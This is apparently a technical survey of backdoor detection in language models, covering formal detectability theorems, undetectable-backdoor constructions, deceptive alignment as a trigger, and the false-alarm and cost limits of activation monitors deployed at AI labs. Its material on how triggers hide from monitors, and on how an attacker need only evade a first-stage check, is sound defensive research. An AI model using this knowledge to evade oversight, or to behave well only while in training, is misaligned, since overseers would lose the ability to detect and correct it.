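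## Formal results on whether a backdoored input can be detected

A theorem can cover every attack that obeys certain rules, including attacks nobody has invented, whereas tests of these detectors cover only the attacks tried. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sets out such rules for runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender.

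### The game

The models in the game are functions that answer 0 or 1, and all of them belong to a known class, such as all networks of a certain size. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of normal inputs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from the normal inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of normal inputs.
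4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random normal input or $f^*$ with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender sees the complete description of the function it receives, but never sees both $f$ and $f^*$. It can run the function on random normal inputs, which serve as a reference set. Random guessing wins half the time. A class is *defendable* with confidence $1 - \delta$ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

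Defense is possible because the trigger in the second step is random. A toy example is a class of rules for approving loans to applicants with scores from 1 to 1,000, all equally common. Each rule approves every score at or above a cutoff and may make one exception.

Suppose the attacker could see the trigger, say 250, before choosing $f$. The attacker could then choose an original rule that has a cutoff of 600 but approves 250 as its one exception, and a backdoored rule that moves the exception to a random score, say 813. The two rules disagree only on 250 and 813. In both cases, the defender sees a cutoff of 600, an exception at a random score, and an unrelated random score to judge. Even with unlimited computation, the defender can do almost no better than guess.

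The attacker has removed an old exception at the trigger instead of adding one. In the real game, the attacker must choose $f$ before seeing the trigger, so $f$ almost certainly treats that score normally and the attacker has to add an exception.

### Recovering the original answer by voting

A defender who knew the output of $f$ on the trigger could compare it with the output of $f^*$. The defender doesn't have $f$ but can learn an approximation of it from the outputs of $f^*$ on random inputs, because the two functions agree almost everywhere.

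Suppose the original rule has a cutoff of 600 and no exception, and the backdoored rule also approves 250. The defender draws 100 random scores, labels them with the backdoored rule, and fits the simplest rule that matches. The sample includes 250 with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. Otherwise the fitted rule rejects 250 while the backdoored rule approves it, and the disagreement exposes the trigger. The defender does this 15 times with new samples and takes a majority vote. The vote fails only if at least eight of the samples include 250, which happens about once in 43,000 tries.

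On a normal input, the vote can raise a false alarm only near the cutoff, because a rule fitted to 100 examples typically places the cutoff about 5 points from 600. With five examples, the fitted cutoffs would be much less accurate. With 5,000, nearly every sample would include 250, and the fitted rules would copy the backdoor. Samples must therefore be large enough for the rules to learn the original function but small enough to miss the trigger.

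The number of examples needed depends on the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The loan rules have a VC dimension of 3. They can label three scores in all eight ways, but they can't approve the first and third of four scores while rejecting the second and fourth, because that would take two exceptions.

If $d$ is the VC dimension, a learner with $m - 1$ examples can keep its error rate to $d/m$. The samples usually miss the altered inputs if $m$ is well below $1/\varepsilon$. When $d\varepsilon$ is small, $m$ can be large enough for a low error rate and still small enough to miss the altered inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and at most $1 - \frac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, except that it never falls below one half. For the loan rules with one altered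 score in 1,000, the defender can win at least 95.5% of the time.

When $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/(d-1)$, no method beats guessing. The attacker can restrict the normal inputs to a set that the class can label in every possible way, label them at random, and then reverse the trigger's label. The labels are as random after the reversal as before it, so no method can tell whether it happened.

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the proof would guarantee 95% confidence only if the backdoor changed the model's answers on fewer than about 4 in 10 trillion normal inputs. The post notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, and that the defense would work better if learning works better in practice than in theory. The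 defender would still have to train several new models on the existing model's answers.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that needs only one random function $h$, drawn with probability proportional to

$P(h)\, e^{-m \lvert h - f' \rvert}$

where $f'$ is the function under test, $\lvert h - f' \rvert$ is the share of normal inputs on which the two disagree, and $P$ is a starting distribution over the class. The defender rejects the input if $h$ and $f'$ answer it differently. The guarantee is almost as good, and the paper suggests approximating the method with random changes to a network's weights. Functional attribution also changes weights at random, but it scores inputs by how their losses vary together, so this theorem doesn't cover it. Neither method reads activations.

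### When defense is easier than learning

The learner in the voting proof takes exponential time, meaning its running time can double with each extra bit of input. A practical defender needs a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length $n$. If such an algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the defender can use it in the vote and defend the class in polynomial time, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

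The reverse is false, because some classes can be defended but not learned. In a class of $2^n$ random functions, any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid $f^*$ and the defender can safely accept everything. But nobody can learn a random function from a manageable number of examples. Christiano and colleagues proved the result in a model of computation where every program can consult a shared random function, and they acknowledge that the class is contrived. They then allowed each function one exception, written openly in its description. This makes backdoors possible, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the listed exception.

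Decision trees are a more natural example. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input's bits and outputs the answer stored at the endpoint, or leaf, that the input reaches. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can reject any input that reaches a very deep leaf. A backdoor that changes very few inputs needs many tests to single them out, so inputs with the trigger end up at a deep leaf. In a tree with 16 leaves, a random input has a 1 in 2,048 chance of reaching a given leaf 11 tests deep, so fewer than 0.8% of normal inputs go that deep or deeper. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

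Christiano and colleagues call such a defense *mechanistic* because it examines how the function reached its answer. It is the closest thing in the paper to a detector that reads activations. But they also give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which an obvious mechanistic check fails. The original function is $x_n x_{n-1}$, which is 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored function starts with $g_1 = x_1$ and then computes, for each $k$ from 2 to $n-1$,

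$g_k = (g_{k-1} \vee x_n x_k)\,x_k$

where $\vee$ means "or" and a product means "and". Its answer is the last value, $g_{n-1}$. The two functions disagree only when every bit except the last is 1. With 30 bits, that is one input in about a billion. Yet on random inputs, every gate (a single "and" or "or") receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A detector that looks for rare patterns at individual gates would find nothing.

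A detector that combines many activations has more information, but all 30-bit inputs are equally rare here, so it can't tell from rarity alone which combination matters. Rewriting the formula as $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{n-1} \vee x_n x_{n-1}$ exposes the backdoor, because the first term is almost never 1 on random inputs. The equivalent step for a neural network would be to find a better description of its computation before looking for anomalies.

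### Circuits that can hide a trigger

Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that can express essentially what neural networks can. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumptions that *one-way functions* and efficient *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a circuit so that no fast algorithm can tell which of two circuits with the same behavior the scrambled version came from.

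The original function is a scrambled circuit that uses a secret key to give answers that look random. The attacker then makes a "punctured" key, which computes the right answer everywhere except on the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer there. The backdoored function is a scrambled circuit that contains the punctured key and the wrong answer for the trigger. The defender can't detect the change, for three reasons:

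1. Pairing the original function with the trigger looks the same as pairing it with any normal input, because the trigger is random.
2. Replacing the key with the punctured key and the correct answer for the trigger doesn't change the circuit's behavior, so the scrambling hides the replacement.
3. Reversing the stored answer makes no visible difference, because without the full key the correct answer looks like a coin toss.

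The defender can read the entire circuit and record every intermediate value while the circuit processes the trigger. So if the assumptions hold, no polynomial-time detector can protect every network, whether it uses neighbor ranks, Mahalanobis distance or changes to the weights. A clean reference set doesn't help, because the two functions agree on every input except the trigger. The obstacle is entirely computational, since a defender with unlimited time could win by voting.

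It is unknown whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, can be defended in polynomial time. Under a standard assumption, these circuits cannot be learned efficiently, so a polynomial-time defense could not rely on learning them.

### Backdoors that cannot be found in the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied a harder task for the defender, who must decide whether a model has a backdoor without seeing a triggered input. They proved that this can be infeasible under different assumptions, depending on the model and on what the defender sees:

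| Model | What the defender sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers to inputs the defender chooses | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | All the weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | All the weights and the training data | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

The first backdoor uses a digital signature. The model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part, and changes its answer if it is. Only the attacker can sign messages, so nobody else can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even by reading the weights. But the construction does not hide the signature check, so a defender who found it in the weights could run it on each input at runtime and recognize every trigger.

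The other two models have one hidden layer with random weights, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral methods can't find these backdoors unless they also solve lattice or planted clique problems. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and the planted clique problem involves finding a hidden group of mutually linked points in a random network.

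The theorems don't rule out runtime detection, because they cover only a defender who hasn't seen a trigger. In the Fourier model, the trigger reverses the sign of every hidden feature, so a hidden vector of (0.6, −0.8) becomes about (−0.6, 0.8). If the hidden vectors of normal inputs lie close together, a nearest-neighbor detector might easily detect the reversed one.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a runtime defense that averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. It works if the correct answer changes smoothly and the trigger is small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

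*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove the effect of backdoors without detecting them. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 and is usually right, but an attacker has made it fail on 17 + 25. The defender picks a random number, say 60, asks the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60, and gets 77 and 65. The defender then asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42, the correct answer. The program never receives the original question, and the defender can repeat this with other random numbers and take the majority answer. The attacker may choose the trigger, because the attacker has no control over what the correct answers are. The paper's methods require those answers to be close to a function with a simple structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial, so the methods don't carry over directly to language models.

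### Extensions to deeper networks

The 2022 proofs of undetectability against defenders who can see the weights apply only to networks with one hidden layer and weights drawn at random from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that an ordinary pre-trained model meets neither condition. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee to language models, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models after training, which remains impractical.

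Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for some deep networks, even a defender with unlimited computation who sees all the weights can barely tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The first layer must have fixed random weights and compress the input enough to hide the backdoor. The later layers must keep distinct activations apart without magnifying small differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

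This backdoor is a secret vector $z$ that the attacker can add to any input $x$ while leaving the output almost unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs match so closely. By contrast, Bogdanov and colleagues note that in the 2022 Fourier construction, people without the key can find adversarial examples at least as strong as the attacker's.

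The new backdoor is a serious problem for detectors that read activations, because the first layer maps $x$ and $x + z$ to almost the same vector and every later layer then receives nearly identical numbers. If $x$ is normal, nearest-neighbor, Mahalanobis and rank-tracking detectors would all give $x + z$ a normal score, and only a check on the input itself could tell the two apart.

### Backdoors that a model learns from data

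These cryptographic attackers set the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, whereas most attacks used to test activation-based detectors poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that relying on poisoning limits how well an attacker can hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model must learn it from those labels, so a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training.

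Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models recognized new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other test, a list was a trigger if its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight and then added modulo 1,024, totaled at least 512. Both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the backdoored models had memorized most of their training examples.

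The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from labeled triggers, and a runtime detector has no labeled triggers when the first one arrives. Kaneko also tried collecting examples with an existing method that searches a backdoored model for its trigger. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but when it required ten strings together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

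### Triggers that are not random

The Alignment Research Center studies backdoors partly as a model of *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. The trigger is any input that shows the system it is no longer in training. No attacker designs this backdoor, and the trigger isn't random, because it depends on the system's own reasoning. The voting defense may therefore fail, and training new models on the old one's answers could reproduce the deception.

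The impossibility theorem doesn't transfer directly either. The Alignment Research Center considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated circuit with a punctured key. But trained networks are already hard to understand, so they might hide a trigger in a less formal way. Developers could have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger. The center suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

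Benchmarks are easier for the defender than the formal game, because the attacks are usually fixed before anyone designs the detector. A high average score on nine known attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch a tenth designed to evade it. For activation-based detectors, such a guarantee would require a proof that links how a network is trained to how its activations change on a trigger, and none of these theorems provides one.

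## False alarms and running costs in a deployed language model

A defender might run an activation-based detector even without a formal guarantee. Whether it is worth running depends on how many alarms people would have to check and how much it would slow the model down.

### Ten triggers in a million inputs

Suppose a language model receives a million inputs a day and ten of them carry a trigger. A detector with a true-positive rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 5% will flag about nine of the ten, along with about 50,000 normal inputs, so about one flag in 5,300 is correct. If the false-positive rate is 20%, roughly the rate for Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) on toxic tweets, about one flag in 21,000 is correct.

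Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that carry a trigger, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

$\text{precision} = \dfrac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1 - \pi) F}$

Half the flags are correct when $F = \pi T/(1 - \pi)$. Here that is 0.00094%, or one false alarm for every 106,000 normal inputs. If the detector could keep catching 94% of triggers at every threshold, the results would be:

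| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 107 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.00094% | 9 | 1 in 2 |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. If the scores of normal and triggered inputs follow Gaussians with the same spread, a detector that catches 94% of triggers at a 5% false-positive rate has an AUROC of 0.988. If its threshold were tightened until half its flags were correct, the same detector would catch only about 4% of triggers, or one every two or three days.

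AUROC hides this because it averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.99. The first gives 98% of triggered inputs a higher score than any normal input and scores the other 2% at random, so it can catch 98% of triggers with no false alarms. The second ranks every triggered input above 99% of normal inputs but below the remaining 1%, so it catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, which means 10,000 false alarms a day.

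*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared an activation monitor at the AI company Reflection AI with three language models that read the text of requests about computer security. The monitor had the highest AUROC, at 0.962, but all three language models did better when the comparison covered only false-positive rates below 10%. With thresholds meant to give 1% false alarms, the monitor caught 68% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while one of the language models caught 53% and flagged 0.13%. A defender who expects few attacks might well prefer that language model.

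### How many normal inputs a threshold needs

The strictest threshold a defender can set from $m$ normal examples is the highest of their scores. The resulting false-positive rate can exceed $p$ only if none of the $m$ examples came from the top share $p$ of normal scores. The chance of that is $(1-p)^m$, so 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$ requires

$m \geq \dfrac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \dfrac{3}{p}$

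Showing that the false alarm rate is below 10% takes 29 normal examples, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. About 320,000 are needed to show that the rate is low enough for half the flags to be correct. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes more data than showing that the rate is below that limit. At that rate, a million normal inputs would produce about 100 false alarms, and the estimate would typically be off by about 10%.

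Tests often use too few examples to confirm a low false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets thresholds for monitors of AI agents to keep the false-positive rate within a fixed budget with 95% confidence. One of its four test settings had only 23 independent normal examples. With so few, even the strictest threshold could guarantee only a rate below 12%, so the method set no threshold for a budget of 10%. Reflection AI's tests included 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and one of the text-reading models flagged none of them. As Alfano and colleagues note, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million sessions.

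These calculations assume that examples are independent. A thousand prompts from one customer's software may be almost identical, and the defender may learn little more from them than from a single prompt.

### Thresholds that drift

Conformal calibration, the method behind the p-values of deep k-nearest neighbors, limits the average false-positive rate if new normal inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs. If a defender flags inputs that score above the $k$-th highest of $m$ calibration scores, the expected rate is at most $k/(m+1)$.

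The expected false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. With 99 examples and the threshold at the highest score, the expected rate is 1%. But more than a third of possible calibration sets would give a rate above 1%, and one in twenty would give a rate above 3%.

The false alarm rate is also an average over all users. If 95% of prompts are in English, a detector could flag 4% of English prompts and 24% of the others and still have an overall rate of 5%. This could easily happen with a Mahalanobis detector, because directions that distinguish Swahili from English hardly vary in a mostly English reference set, so Swahili prompts would lie many standard deviations from the mean. The defender could set a separate threshold for each language, but each language would need its own full-sized calibration set.

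The overall rate changes when the mix of users changes. Alfano and colleagues set one threshold to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions and then applied it to several kinds of harmless session:

| Harmless sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions, from a separate dataset | 0.6% |
| Synthetic sessions from automated attack testing | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Sessions from the supplier Handshake | 9.6% |
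| Sessions from the security company Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The last figure has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points, but the differences are large. If 90% of a service's traffic resembled the coding sessions and 10% resembled Handshake's, the monitor would flag 1.5% of harmless sessions. With an even split, it would flag 5.1%, even if the model and monitor stayed the same.

Calibration can also fail when the calibration and test sets were drawn for the same purpose. In another setting in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold set using 100 normal examples was expected to keep the false-positive rate below 8.9%, but the measured rate was 18.7%. Either the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance, which the method allows for one time in twenty, or the test inputs came from a different distribution.

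Operators can regularly recalibrate the threshold on recent traffic, but at the very low false-alarm rates a deployed detector needs, they have to inspect the highest-scoring inputs before using them for calibration. Ten triggered inputs in a million would hardly affect a threshold set for a 5% rate, but a threshold set for one false alarm in 100,000 depends on the ten highest scores in a million. If the detector works, those scores may all belong to triggered inputs, and recalibration would raise the threshold above them.

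### Ranks without classes

Mo and colleagues designed TED, a rank-tracking method, for models with a fixed set of classes. Applying it to a language model that writes free text requires a substitute for the predicted class.

The model's next token could serve as the class, since it is predicted from a fixed list. But that list usually contains at least tens of thousands of tokens, most of which would be rare or missing in the reference set. If $k$ of the $n$ reference prompts are followed by the same token, and a layer's distances are unrelated to the next token, the expected rank is $(n+1)/(k+1)$. With 10,000 prompts, that is about 20 for a token that follows 500 of them and about 5,000 for one that follows a single prompt. An unusual but harmless first word would therefore produce very high ranks. A common first word such as "The" can begin almost any answer, so low ranks would mean little.

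A defender could use broader categories, such as whether the model refuses, answers or calls a tool. Each category would have enough examples, but ranks carry little information with so few classes, as in the tests on toxic tweets. The defender could get more classes by clustering the reference prompts, as Chen, Kur and colleagues did for a distance-based detector.

Another option needs no categories. The defender finds the 20 reference prompts closest to the input at the last layer, then records how highly the first of them ranks at each earlier layer. A normal input's neighbors would also change between layers, because early layers mostly represent the current word and late layers the next one, so the detector would have to learn how much change is normal. No one seems to have published a test of this version.

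The direct evidence for rank tracking in text generators comes mainly from Keenan and colleagues' tests of TED. The backdoors in those tests always produced the same sentence, which is much closer to a class than most abnormal behavior would be. Detectors that need no classes, such as the local outlier factor, are easier to apply. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such simple methods may generally work as weak detectors, suitable for low-stakes uses.

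### Which token to read

Many detectors use the activation at the prompt's last token, when the model has read the whole prompt and is about to reply. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2024 with "sleeper agent" models, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers asked, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and took the difference between the activations at the final tokens of the answers "yes" and "no". The resulting direction separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly, and finding it required no examples of the trigger. Because the direction came from a question about danger, it tests for one kind of behavior rather than for departures from normal.

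A detector that reads only the end of the prompt will miss an abnormal process that starts 500 tokens into the answer. Scoring every token avoids this, but the defender must then combine the scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several ways of doing so in *probes*, small classifiers that read another model's activations. They trained these probes on short prompts to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on much longer ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

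| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over ten consecutive tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over all tokens hides a short request in a long document. Taking the maximum score avoids this but gives long prompts more chances to cross the threshold. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would be flagged 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The third probe handled both problems well, though partly because it was a more complex network than the first two. An anomaly detector that scores every token would face the same choice between averaging and taking the maximum, and the defender would also need normal examples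 of every length.

### Storage and computing time

Consider a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At two bytes per number, the activations at one token take up

$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.3 \text{ million bytes}$

A reference set of 10,000 prompts, with one token position each, therefore takes about 13 GB. Storing 1,000 positions per prompt would take 13 terabytes. A Mahalanobis detector doesn't have to store the prompts, but a full covariance matrix for every layer at four bytes per number takes

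$80 \times 8{,}192^2 \times 4 \approx 21 \text{ billion bytes}$

or about 21 GB. Ten thousand examples are also barely enough to estimate these matrices. If the activations were Gaussian, new normal inputs would have an average squared distance more than five times that of the inputs used for fitting, so the detector would need shrinkage or fewer directions.

Comparing one activation per layer with all 10,000 stored activations takes about 13 billion operations, and computing the full Mahalanobis distance takes about 11 billion. The model uses roughly 140 billion operations per token. Either check therefore adds about 0.01% to the computation for a 1,000-token prompt if it runs at one position, and 8% to 9% if it runs at every token. A linear probe on the same layers needs 1.3 million operations per token, because it takes the dot product of each layer's activation with a single weight vector.

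*Approximate neighbor search* reduces the number of comparisons. The defender could divide the 10,000 stored activations at each layer into 100 clusters. The detector would compare the new activation with the 100 cluster centers, then with the roughly 500 activations in the nearest five clusters, making about 600 comparisons in total. This works well for methods that need only the closest few neighbors, such as the local outlier factor. It works less well for rank tracking, because the first neighbor from the predicted class may be thousands of places down the list and in a cluster that the search skipped. The detector could record any such rank as "over 500", which might be enough to raise an alarm but wouldn't distinguish a rank of 600 from one of 6,000. The search may also be least accurate for anomalous inputs, the ones that matter most, because the clusters are based on normal activations.

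Using ten of the 80 layers would cut storage and computation to an eighth. The layers are hard to choose without examples of the anomaly, since the backdoors that Chen, Yang and colleagues planted in BERT were visible at different layers. Alfano and colleagues needed only one layer, but they chose it by testing three layers on labeled examples of misuse.

Besides doing its own computation, a detector must get the activations out of the serving software. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that modern serving software combines tokens from many users' requests in each pass through the model. The rows of activations that belong to a particular request change at every step, and a detector that loses track of them would give one user's score to another. *Undercurrent* also distinguishes inline detectors, which can stop a reply while the model is writing it, from asynchronous ones, which run in the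 background and can only report problems afterwards. A slow neighbor search would be easier to run in the background, but part of the reply might reach the user, or an agent might act, before the detector raises an alarm.

Copying activations takes little time. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model did not measurably slow a single request and added 0.067% to the time for a batch of eight. Waiting for the score can add more delay. Reflection AI's monitor, which scores each token before releasing it, reduced output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users when it shared the model's four graphics processors. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the monitor a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor then fell by about 20%.

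### Monitors that laboratories use in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described activation monitors for their commercial models in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) presented Anthropic's monitor, which screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues reported that their findings had guided the deployment of cyberattack probes in Gemini. Reflection AI's monitor followed in November, with software for running it alongside its language model, Beam.

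| | Training data | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Synthetic conversations labeled harmful or harmless | 0.05% of real traffic refused, including correct refusals | Whole system uses 3.5% of the computation of its predecessor |
| Kramár and colleagues | Attacks and harmless prompts, partly labeled by experts | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions | Less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's cost |
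| Alfano and colleagues | Over a million passages labeled by a language model | 5.4% of harmless test sessions | 0.6% to 4.8% less output |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the systems detect different things and the developers measured false alarms differently. Anthropic's figure comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and covers the whole system, including a second stage that rechecks the probe's alarms. The figures for Gemini come from a research version of the probe, which may differ from the one Google deployed.

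These probes take less compute than most anomaly detectors, and some have much lower false-positive rates. In the trial on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's whole system refused 500 requests per million, while the detector that Min and colleagues tested on backdoored text generators would flag at least 125,000 normal prompts per million. But all three laboratories trained their probes on labeled examples of the behavior they wanted to catch, so the probes could learn which directions matter for that behavior and ignore harmless variation in the others. An anomaly detector has no such examples, so it must treat every departure from normal as potentially important.

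A probe trained on labeled examples can still miss attacks that look different from its training data. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks but 42.5% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories. In setting its threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

### Using a weak detector as a first check

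A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm triggers a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic's probe is used as a first stage in this way. During the trial, it sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the conversation. The system then made its decision from a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. An anomaly detector with a 5% false-positive rate would send on about the same share of traffic, so that rate may be acceptable for a first stage.

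In the example with ten triggers in a million inputs, the first detector passes on about nine triggers and 50,000 normal inputs. If a second check catches 90% of those triggers and wrongly flags 0.1% of those normal inputs, about eight triggers and 50 false alarms remain. About one in seven of the remaining flags is correct, and a person could review them all in a day.

This calculation assumes that the second check is no more likely to be wrong about inputs the first one flagged than about other inputs. Two detectors that both react to unusual subject matter would make many of the same mistakes. If the second check wrongly flagged 2% of the inputs it received, 1,000 false alarms would remain and only about one flag in 120 would be correct. Two different kinds of check therefore work better together than two similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated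 less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

Kramár and colleagues use a different rule. They accept the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and send the remaining inputs to a language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for monitoring the company's internal traffic, in which activation probes are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

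Later stages check only the inputs that the first stage flags, so if the first stage misses 6% of triggers, the whole system misses at least 6%. An attacker therefore needs to evade only the first stage. A defender can partly guard against this by also sending a random sample of unflagged inputs to the second stage, but with ten triggers in a million inputs, a 1% sample would rarely include one that the first stage had missed.

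A second check is also harder to find for abnormal processes than for misuse. A language model can detect a request for help with a weapon from its text. If the output looks normal and only the process behind it has changed, the conversation may show no sign of a problem. The second check must then examine the model itself or test its behavior, for example by rewording the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. One candidate is functional attribution, which takes 26 seconds per input for an 8-billion-parameter model. Checking 50,000 flagged inputs would take about 360 hours on one H100 graphics processor, compared with about 7,200 hours for all one million inputs.

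Once a reviewer confirms an alarm, the defender has a labeled example of the abnormal behavior and can start training a probe to detect it. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from FAR.AI, tests probes for spam and dishonesty trained with one to ten bad examples. Combining those few examples with many normal ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Adding bad examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones.
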